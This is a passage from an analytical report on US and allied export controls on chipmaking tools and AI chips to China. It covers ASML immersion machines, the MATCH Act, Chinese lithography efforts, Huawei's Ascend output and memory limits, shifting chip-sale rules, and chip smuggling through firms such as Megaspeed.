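| 2024 | $49.5 billion | 41% |
| 2025 | below the 2024 level | 33% |
| 2026 | no final figure yet | about 20% |

China's share of ASML's sales jumped partly because chipmakers in other countries postponed orders in 2023. Toolmakers' executives also said in 2024 that Chinese customers were stockpiling. The heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, expected Chinese purchases to fall because customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought, which suggests that many tools had not yet been installed.

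Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion sales in 2024. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines that year, so Chinese buyers probably got about 90, worth $5–7 billion. The purchases postponed much of the effect of the controls, possibly by many years, depending on how long the fabs can keep the machines running.

### Keeping foreign machines running

Toolmakers keep full-time staff at customers' fabs to calibrate machines and replace parts. Fedasiuk and Torres say immersion machines need specialized maintenance about every six months. Unlike American firms, ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do this work at China's advanced fabs. Some experts think the tools there would stop working within a year if that service ended.

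ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would halt. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire Chinese engineers for this work, often through subcontractors, and those engineers would still be in China if their employers left. Chinese fabs have also been using independent engineers and gray-market parts to rebuild older ASML machines. The Soviet-era steel plants that received training suggest that such know-how can remain after the supplier who taught it leaves.

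Parts are a bigger problem. The laser that provides an immersion machine's light wears out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. A Chinese firm, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply a replacement, but nobody knows how well a fleet of machines would run on Chinese lasers. According to ChinaTalk, China could eventually replace foreign etching and deposition tools, with some loss of speed, but losing its ASML machines might halt its advanced chipmaking for some years.

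### The MATCH Act

Members of the US Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. In its original form, the bill would ban selling or servicing "chokepoint" equipment, such as immersion machines, anywhere in China. It would also cut off foreign tools and support for every plant run by SMIC, Huawei, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and Yangtze Memory, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026).

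Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to their firms under the foreign direct product rule, by which it claims authority over foreign goods that depend on American technology. Many parts of ASML's machines depend on American technology, including light sources from Cymer in California.

Lawmakers soon softened the bill. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that by May they had dropped a blanket ban on one type of etching tool. In June, Representative Baumgartner (2026) offered a version for the annual defense bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It gave allies 240 days, which the government could extend by up to 60. It also required licenses for servicing instead of banning it, exempted existing foreign-owned fabs in China from its countrywide ban,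 and expired after five years. ChinaTalk had expected the act to make the controls almost impossible for a president to loosen, but an expiry date would make that protection temporary.

Under this version, officials listing chokepoint tools would have to consider whether China could make comparable ones in high volume. A tool would not count as replaceable if Chinese firms made only a few test machines a year, so the United States could keep denying it to China.

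The Dutch government objects mainly to being told what its companies may sell. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, quotes Prime Minister Rob Jetten calling the U.S. bill "extremely unwise." The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on controls together. Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML argues that a blockade would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技.

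The bill's supporters answer that the allies have had years to act voluntarily and that American toolmakers have lost service business that their Dutch and Japanese competitors kept. ChinaTalk adds that the allies already accept some American authority over foreign-made tools, because they let the United States use the same rule against smuggling through other countries.

The outcome was still open in early December 2026. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). But Senator Ruben Gallego called the MATCH Act too broad and said it might be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister planned to go to Washington to lobby against the act.

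### What Chinese toolmakers sell

China's semiconductor industry association says Chinese toolmakers supplied 35% of the equipment Chinese fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Tom's Hardware gives the shares by type of tool.

| Type of tool | Local share, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Etching and deposition | over 40% |
| Inspection and measurement | 25% |
| Lithography | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging |
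| All tools | 35% |

The starting point is uncertain, since CSIS calculated a local share of 9.6% for 2023 and the research firm Bernstein estimated 15%. Stockpiling also distorts the trend. If Chinese toolmakers sold $10 billion of tools in each of two years while total spending fell from $50 billion to $40 billion, their share would rise from 20% to 25% with no increase in sales. But this effect alone cannot explain a rise from 10–15% to 35%.

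Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, makes etching, deposition and other machines. Its revenue was 27.1 billion yuan (about $4 billion) in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6.05 billion yuan in all of 2020. A minority of its sales come from equipment for making batteries and solar cells. AMEC, which specializes in etching, increased revenue and profit each by more than 30% in 2025. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen company, displayed about 30 tools at a trade fair in March 2025. It is widely linked to Huawei, though Huawei denies any affiliation.

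Since the end of 2025, Chinese chipmakers adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic firms. In March 2026, the heads of Naura, Yangtze Memory and other leading companies still described the country's tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked the government to consolidate it.

Lithography is the main gap. The state-backed company SMEE has long been China's leading maker of lithography machines, but the most advanced model it sells is a dry DUV machine for 90 nm chips. It announced an immersion machine for 28 nm chips in 2023, but no fab is known to have used it. In December 2025 it won a government contract for a machine with an alignment error of 15 nm, six times that of ASML's best immersion machines. That is accurate enough for older chips but not for fine multi-patterning.

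### Immersion machines for testing

In July 2026, news reports said that a state-owned Shanghai company had started low-volume production of immersion machines. Reuters identified the company as Aishengna, which had absorbed engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a startup with ties to Huawei. It plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The first are going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for their engineers to test whether the machines are good enough for production.

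The Yuliangsheng version of the machine, which SMIC began testing in 2025, resembles one that ASML introduced in 2008, according to a Financial Times comparison. It reportedly prints 28 nm chips with single exposures and could make 7 nm chips with several. Nobody has published its speed, alignment error or yield. Five machines are about 4% of ASML's deliveries in a typical year, and 20 would be less than a quarter of the number Chinese fabs probably bought from ASML in 2024.

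The design also depends on imports. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical parts come from Japan, and *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the machine under test uses lenses from Germany's Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography lenses only to ASML. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) notes that Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the resist that immersion machines need. The sellers could therefore slow production by refusing to sell parts and materials, without blocking sales of finished machines.

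Huawei now seems to be organizing the effort. It invests in parts makers and helps them get their machines into fabs, a role that a Bernstein analyst compared to managing a project with thousands of vendors and customers. As a result, Chinese lithography firms have demanding users who report faults, which Soviet toolmakers lacked.

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected that China would not make immersion machines at commercial scale until the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents the July reports as an embarrassment for that forecast. The forecast could still turn out to be right, because handing five machines to customers for testing is far short of commercial scale. It will look too cautious if the 20 machines appear in 2027 and fabs use them to make chips at a reasonable yield.

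### EUV light but no chips

China's EUV program is at an earlier stage. A Reuters investigation found that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype in early 2025. The prototype produces EUV light, but as of August 2026 it was not known to have printed a wafer. The government wants it to make chips by 2028, though people involved told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

Light-source power is one of the hardest problems. The sources in ASML's production machines deliver about 600 watts of EUV light. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different method. In October 2026 a Shanghai startup showed a 15-watt source, with 90% of it reportedly from Chinese suppliers. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put that source three to five years from mass production. A 15-watt source needs 40 times as long as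 a 600-watt one to deliver the same amount of light, so a machine built around it could print very few wafers an hour.

Besides a brighter light source, a working EUV machine needs extremely smooth mirrors, precise moving stages and suitable resist. ASML shipped prototypes to research centers in 2006 but did not have machines ready for mass production until the late 2010s. China may go faster because it knows the approach works and has hired former ASML engineers, including Lin Nan, who leads one of the light-source teams. But it has to develop the suppliers as well as the machine.

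### Did the controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

Opponents of the controls can point out that the local share roughly tripled in the three years after the United States imposed its broadest tool controls. Fear of American restrictions did change Chinese policy from 2018, when the United States cut off the telecom company ZTE. After that, the central government told local governments to do everything they could for the chip industry.

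CSIS finds instead that China made its greatest progress in industries that faced no export controls, such as solar cells and electric vehicles. Tesla's Shanghai factory, which opened with Beijing's encouragement, now gets more than 95% of its parts locally, and the suppliers it helped to develop also sell to its Chinese competitors. In a 2024 review of semiconductors, Bernstein expected China to beat its 2015 targets for designing and making chips, but thought it might miss those for tools and materials. CSIS concludes that the difficulty of a technology predicts Chinese progress better than whether it is controlled.

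This is only weak evidence that controls slow a rival down, because governments choose to control the things a rival finds hardest to make. China would probably have progressed more slowly on EUV machines than on solar cells even if ASML had sold it the machines freely.

Comparing different chipmaking tools doesn't settle whether denial builds up local firms either. The local share is highest in etching and deposition, where American firms are strong and American rules have been strictest, and lowest in lithography, where ASML kept selling and servicing immersion machines. This pattern is consistent with denial helping local firms. But etching is also easier to learn than lithography, and in inspection, where the American firm KLA leads, the local share is only 25%.

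Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers was already growing very fast before 2022, and its growth then slowed somewhat. CSIS offers two possible explanations. The 2022 rules stopped American firms from selling parts and advice to Chinese toolmakers, which may have slowed the toolmakers just as demand for their tools rose. Or Chinese fabs may have spent so much stockpiling foreign tools that they had less to spend on domestic ones.

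Most Chinese tools go to fabs making older chips, which can still legally buy many foreign tools. Chinese toolmakers gained customers there mainly because of subsidies, the rule on domestic purchases and fear of future controls. The controls probably increased all three, so they may well have sped up Chinese progress in etching, deposition and cleaning. There is little sign that they have sped up progress in lithography. China's 2015 plan called for domestic immersion machines before 2025, and the first reached customers for testing around the time that deadline passed.

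### The 2020 forecast six years later

Khan and Flynn's 0.2% figure has not been tested, because no government adopted the policy it assumed. Chinese fabs kept buying immersion machines in large numbers and ASML kept repairing them, so China's advanced production grew. SEMI expected fabs in China to have nearly a third of the world's capacity by 2025. That figure includes foreign-owned fabs, so it is not directly comparable with Khan and Flynn's 15.2%, but the share has clearly not dropped toward 10.6%.

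Some of their other expectations are easier to check. They said China had little chance of developing a fully domestic tool industry in the foreseeable future. That prediction still holds, though Chinese firms have taken a much larger share of the market than it suggests. They expected the EUV ban to keep Chinese fabs from getting past 7 nm, but SMIC has since made 5 nm chips, at low yields and a high cost. They also expected foreign toolmakers to lose little revenue in the long run. In July 2026 ASML raised its sales forecast for the year to €43–45 billion, even as China's share of its machine sales shrank.

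The EUV ban is the only part of the proposal that governments have applied consistently, and it has lasted seven years. SMIC had already ordered an EUV machine when the Dutch government canceled the license, so we can be fairly sure China would have such machines by now without the ban. Because Chinese chipmakers lack them, they still need extra exposures and discard more chips. As a lasting constraint, the EUV ban is the clearest success among the tool controls.

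Governments did the reverse of what Khan and Flynn proposed for chips. From October 2022 the United States denied China the best AI chips while ASML was still selling China immersion machines. That gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market and left them some of the tools they needed to serve it.

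## From lithography machines to AI chips

Governments deny China chipmaking tools to limit its compute, so the effect has to be measured in AI chips rather than machines. China's immersion machines can print far more AI chips than its companies now make. Its compute lags because its chips are much weaker than Nvidia's and it has too little fast memory to go with them. The lack of EUV machines explains much of the chips' weakness but less of the memory shortage.

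### What one machine can print in a year

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Nvidia's newest AI chip, Rubin, and Huawei's Ascend 950 each combine two processor dies in one package. If lithography is the only limit, a machine's yearly output is

chips = (wafers per hour × hours in use ÷ exposures per wafer) × dies per wafer × yield ÷ 2.

Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that an EUV machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. He also said that the 3 nm wafers Rubin needs go through about 70 lithography steps, 20 of them on EUV machines.

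Fedasiuk and Torres put the speed of immersion machines at 275–330 wafers an hour. If SMIC exposes the dozen or so finest layers three times each on average, a wafer needs 36 exposures for those layers. The table counts only these exposures, uses the lower speed, and assumes the same running time as for EUV.

A wafer 300 mm across holds about

π × 300² / 4*A* − π × 300 / √(2*A*)

dies of area *A* in square millimeters, where the second term removes the incomplete dies at the edge. The Ascend 950's dies are about 400 mm², and the table assumes 800 mm² for Rubin's, close to the largest a lithography machine can print. For yield, it assumes 0.1 fatal flaws per square centimeter at TSMC and 0.26 at SMIC. The SMIC figure follows from an example in which Epoch AI supposes that 70% of the dies for a Huawei phone chip work.

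| Step | EUV machine, Rubin | Immersion machine, Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour | 75 | 275 |
| Hours in use a year | 7,884 | 7,884 |
| Finest-layer exposures per wafer | 20 | 36 |
| Finished wafers a year | 29,600 | 60,200 |
| Dies per wafer | 65 | 143 |
| Yield | 45% | 35% |
| Chips a year | 430,000 | 1.5 million |
| Operations per second per chip | 35 quadrillion | 2 quadrillion |
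| Yearly output, in Rubin chips | 430,000 | 86,000 |

The immersion machine prints more than three times as many chips as the EUV machine, because it works faster and its dies are smaller. But a Rubin chip, made with the EUV machine, does 17.5 times as much arithmetic per second (on four-bit numbers, which labs often use to run models), so the EUV machine yields five times as much compute.

The comparison probably overstates the immersion machine's output, since 275 wafers an hour is a rated speed and the machine also has to print some of the coarser layers. If it printed every layer (about 100 exposures per wafer) at half the rated speed, it would make 270,000 Ascends a year, equal in compute to 16,000 Rubins. EUV machines may also be slower than Patel thinks. Chen, in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, infers that those in one memory fab process fewer than 50 wafers an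 hour. At 50 an hour and 80% running time, the EUV machine would make about 260,000 Rubins a year, still 16 times as much compute as the immersion machine.

Patel also calculated how many EUV machines are needed to make the chips for a data center. A gigawatt of Rubin chips takes 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 memory wafers. Together, these wafers need about 2 million EUV exposures, which is a year's work for three and a half machines. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the data center costs about $50 billion. Refusing to sell a few machines can therefore prevent a much larger investment in AI.

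### Enough machines for Huawei's chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Even at a pessimistic 270,000 chips per machine per year, six immersion machines could print them all. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* reports that China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024. Many of them make older chips or memory, but the number of machines is not what limits Huawei to 1.5 million chips.

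SMIC's advanced production lines are not the limit either. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nm and below was 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call this estimate conservative. At the table's yield, and if a fifth of finished packages fail, each wafer gives about 20 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million of these in 2026, which would take 4,500 wafers a month, less than a tenth of SMIC's capacity.

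Epoch AI compares output across chips in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. An Ascend 950 is worth about half an H100, and Nvidia's 2026 output is worth 23 million H100s. If SMIC used all 60,000 wafers a month for Ascend 950s, it could make 14 million a year, worth nearly a third of Nvidia's output. At a yield of 10% instead of 35%, the share would be 9%. Lithography would start to matter at 60,000 wafers a month, since SMIC would need about 70 immersion machines at the pessimistic rate. SMIC would also have to stop making phone chips, which Huawei needs too.

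SMIC could add this capacity partly because tools for less advanced chips also work for 7 nm. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* reports, citing industry sources, that a 7 nm line can sometimes reuse more than 90% of the equipment from a 14 nm line. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. One was on the US Entity List, while the other could import tools for older chips.

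### Smaller dies for a poor yield

Yield explains some of Huawei's design choices. Its previous flagship, the Ascend 910C, used two dies of about 665 mm², many of them made by TSMC. At the flaw rate assumed for SMIC, only 18% of dies that size would work, compared with 35% of the Ascend 950's smaller dies. The smaller dies also waste less silicon at the wafer's edge. With them, SMIC gets about twice as much working silicon from each wafer, but each chip has 40% less silicon than the 910C.

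In March, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) found that SMIC's newest process, N+3, had produced a good phone chip, but judged its yields too low for large data-center chips. Epoch AI believes that Huawei's Ascend 950 uses N+3 and that one version was in mass production by then. Both could be right if Huawei accepts yields that a commercial firm would not. In May, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considered whether smaller dies, better packaging and a doubling of SMIC's wafer output could make up for the older process.

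SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. At that pace, most wafers SMIC starts after April become chips the next year.

### The memory shortage

Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese firms have only recently begun making. On December 2, 2024, the United States announced a ban on selling advanced HBM to China, with full compliance required by December 31. In that month, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues found, Samsung sent China 7 million stacks. China's total stockpile reached 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Huawei had also obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in breach of export controls.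 Many of the AI chips Huawei sold in 2025 therefore combined a Taiwanese processor with South Korean memory.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out around the end of 2025. They thought China's main memory maker, CXMT, would produce only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs, and that Huawei would therefore make fewer than a million chips. They considered slower kinds of memory unsuitable for the leading AI models.

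Huawei used slower memory anyway. Half of its expected 2026 output is the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses memory similar to the type in phones. The chip handles the stage when a model reads the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but moves little data to and from memory. Huawei saves high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the 950DT, which is better at writing the answer. Epoch AI estimates the mix as follows.

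| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Together these chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and those with foreign memory account for about 43% of that total. The amount of smuggling is very uncertain. Epoch AI inferred it from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors and called its estimate highly speculative.

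SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's monthly wafer starts for HBM to rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues reported that CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, was still not on the Entity List in September 2025, and could buy equipment from Japan to make the vertical connections through an HBM stack. When a newer stacking machine was unavailable, an older one could do the work more slowly at little extra cost. Tool controls have therefore leaked for memory much as they have for processors.

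Demand still exceeds what Huawei can make. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up. Other Chinese designers compete for the same memory and SMIC wafers. One of them, Cambricon, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* (Tom's Hardware).

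### China's share of world compute

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output doubled within a year. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited a reported target of 400,000 Ascend chips. Later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed 800,000 as a "very aggressive" case, twice the highest public estimate known to the think tank. That assumption was about right. According to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, the research firm IDC counted 812,000 from Huawei, 265,000 from Alibaba's chip unit and 1.65 million from all Chinese vendors.

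Some of the disagreement about 2026 comes from counting dies in one case and chips in another. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relayed a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies. Its main chips use two dies each, so that is up to about 800,000 chips, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate.

Estimates of the share of compute also differ in what they compare.

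| Source | Share | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 | Huawei with Nvidia, if Huawei makes 800,000, then 2 million, then 4 million chips |
| Epoch AI | Just under 4% in 2026, at most 6% | Huawei with Nvidia, using memory from any source |
| Epoch AI | About 0.5% in 2026, 1% in 2028 | Huawei with Nvidia, using only Chinese HBM |
| Fedasiuk and Torres | 1–2% | China's capacity with that of the US-led chip industry |

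Epoch AI attributes about 80% of China's domestic AI compute to Huawei, which puts China's total 2026 output at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 4.6% of the combined output of Nvidia and China. If Google, Amazon, AMD and others together add half as much compute as Nvidia, China's share of the world total is about 3%.

With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output in 2026 would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in arithmetic but 1.4% in memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory. Bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate a model's answer, so Huawei would be less far behind in that work.

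Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including Nvidia chips they had bought. The figures above do not measure how much of the world's compute China can use.

### Where the shortfall comes from

Epoch AI separates the effect of memory from that of the processors by asking what Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM. In that case, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which gives it about 200 times as much compute in total. Epoch AI expects this gap to be about 100 times in 2028, with Nvidia having 11 times as much memory and getting nine times as much compute from each gigabyte.

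Memory accounts for about six of the seven and a half doublings in the gap in 2026, but only about three and a half of the six and a half in 2028. If Huawei had processors as good as Nvidia's in 2026 but still only Chinese HBM, its output would rise less than threefold. The effect of lacking advanced lithography is small for now but growing.

Much of the memory gap comes from refusing to sell China HBM, a finished component, rather than from refusing to sell it the tools to make HBM. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, equivalent to about 17% of Nvidia's output. This overstates what open trade would have allowed, since 5 million 910Cs need 40 million HBM stacks and even Nvidia is struggling to get enough. Still, Huawei would almost certainly have made far more chips than it did.

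The processors' weakness has more to do with tools. Of the 17.5-fold difference between Rubin and the Ascend 950, a factor of about two comes from TSMC's denser process, which fits 224 million transistors into a square millimeter, versus SMIC's 113 million. Another factor of two comes from Rubin's larger dies. Huawei chose smaller dies largely because of SMIC's low yields, which extra exposures make worse. EUV machines would therefore probably have narrowed the gap by a factor of up to four, though SMIC would also have needed years of practice with them.

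The remaining factor of about four comes from clock speed, power use and the design of the arithmetic units. Design is probably not the main problem, since CSIS judged Huawei's 2023 phone chip at least as good as the best Western designs of the 7 nm generation. Newer processes use less energy per operation, so a chip can do more work before it overheats. Part of this factor is therefore also due to the missing tools, but nobody has measured how much.

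Software, which has little to do with chipmaking tools, widens the gap in practice. Huawei's programming system, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips. It planned to ship a system in late 2026 that links 8,192 Ascends, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. In a network that large, distant chips communicate more slowly than neighboring ones, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well the system works.

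### When China has enough memory

As CXMT expands its memory production, Huawei will need more performance from its processors. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year, 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. Without EUV machines, SMIC would still be making chips at 5–7 nm, while TSMC would fit twice as many transistors into the same area.

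Huawei hopes to escape this limit by stacking one layer of processor circuits on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. The method gives its 2026 phone chip 54% more transistors per square millimeter than its predecessor. Huawei plans to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030, two years after Nvidia is likely to stack chips that TSMC makes with a much finer process.

Stacking large dies is much harder. If 70% of the phone dies work, about half of all random pairs will have two good dies. At the same flaw rate, only about one pair in eight would work for dies of 400 mm², and one or two in a hundred for 800 mm². A manufacturer can avoid most of this loss by testing dies first and bonding only the good ones, but this requires a special bonding machine.

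Export controls mostly do not cover bonding machines. Epoch AI found that China could still buy the main equipment for aligning and bonding two layers, though controls cover some of the etching and deposition tools it would need to stack three or more. Chinese firms are buying more from Besi, the Dutch company that leads in machines for bonding individual dies. In the last quarter of 2025, 45% of Besi's sales were in China, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

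## Denying finished chips

Chinese factories will make only about 3% of the world's new AI compute in 2026, so Chinese labs still want foreign chips. Refusing to sell chips to the labs slows them much sooner than refusing to sell chipmaking machines to Chinese fabs. The effect can also fade sooner, because the labs can stockpile chips, smuggle them, rent them abroad or wait for domestic ones. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has reversed itself several times.

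### Equipment that ages quickly

AI chips go out of date within a few years even if they still work, whereas a good lathe lasts for decades. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's data-center chips has doubled every 1.43 years for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. At that rate, a new chip does about seven times as much arithmetic as a four-year-old one. Memory bandwidth has doubled only about every 3.3 years, so the new chip reads its memory little more than twice as fast. Old chips therefore keep more of their value for tasks limited by memory bandwidth, such as generating a model's answers.

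Labs usually retire old chips because new ones do far more work with the same electricity. A lab that cannot buy new chips will run its old ones longer, but it still falls behind, because the computing that AI models need doubles every six to ten months. A lab whose compute stays the same for a year ends the year with 25% to 43% of what it needs to keep pace.

Chip denial begins to hurt within months, but a lab that gets around it also recovers quickly. A smuggled or rented chip works as well as one bought legally, and a lab needs far less know-how to use a chip than a fab needs to run a lithography machine.

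### Four years of rules and reversals

The October 2022 rules aimed to strangle China's AI and supercomputing industries by cutting off their access to high-end chips, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. They covered the whole country because American officials thought that Chinese companies would share whatever they had with the military. Later changes tightened some controls and loosened others.

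| Date | What the United States did | Chinese access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licenses to sell China chips above certain speeds | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Widened the range of chips and covered Chinese-owned companies in other countries | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Banned sales of advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses worldwide | No change, since it never enforced the rule |
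| April 2025 | Required licenses for Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 again | Looser |
| January 2026 | Began to consider license applications for Nvidia's H200 chip | Looser |
| November 2026 | Required licenses for foreign data centers that rent a lot of compute to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The 2022 rule applied to chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia then sold China versions of its A100 and H100 chips with slower connections, named the A800 and H800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticizes the rule for relying too much on connection speed and for underestimating what a lab could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

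The 2023 rule stopped sales of the A800 and H800, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits. The H20 does about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100 but reads its memory faster, so it is poor for training models but good for running them. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

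In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that this kind of loosening would narrow the gap between Nvidia's best chip and the best one it could sell to China from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, set the conditions in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Sales of a chip to China cannot exceed half the number the seller has shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples before export. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for the tests, and the government collects a 25% tariff on them. Exports to Chinese-owned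 data centers in other countries still face a presumption of denial.

Few H200s reached Chinese labs despite American approvals. In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. Each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

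By November the Chinese government was the main obstacle to H200 imports. Some 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them without explanation. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion would buy only about 90,000 chips at about $27,000 each. If 600,000 is right, the chips in Hong Kong had more than half as much compute as China's own chipmakers will add in 2026.

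### Smuggled chips

Smugglers can buy chips through third-country companies with no visible connection to China. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* reports that in December 2024 the United States added 140 organizations, including some in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, to its Entity List because of the risk of such diversion. Nobody knows how many chips get through, but the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its best guess.

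The largest known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes its growth, drawing on New York Times reporting. In October 2023, the United States barred sales of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. Three weeks later, a newly formed Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. After the Chinese company Alibaba committed to being a major customer, Megaspeed raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Its suppliers needed no licenses because it was formally a Singapore company.

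Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire thinks one of those customers may have been Aivres, an American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur is on the Entity List, but American rules do not stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, 2026, that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and argued that no company could stop smuggling alone. McGuire found the testimony evasive about how many chips Megaspeed had received. Without that number, the government cannot tell how much smuggling has offset the denial of chips to China.

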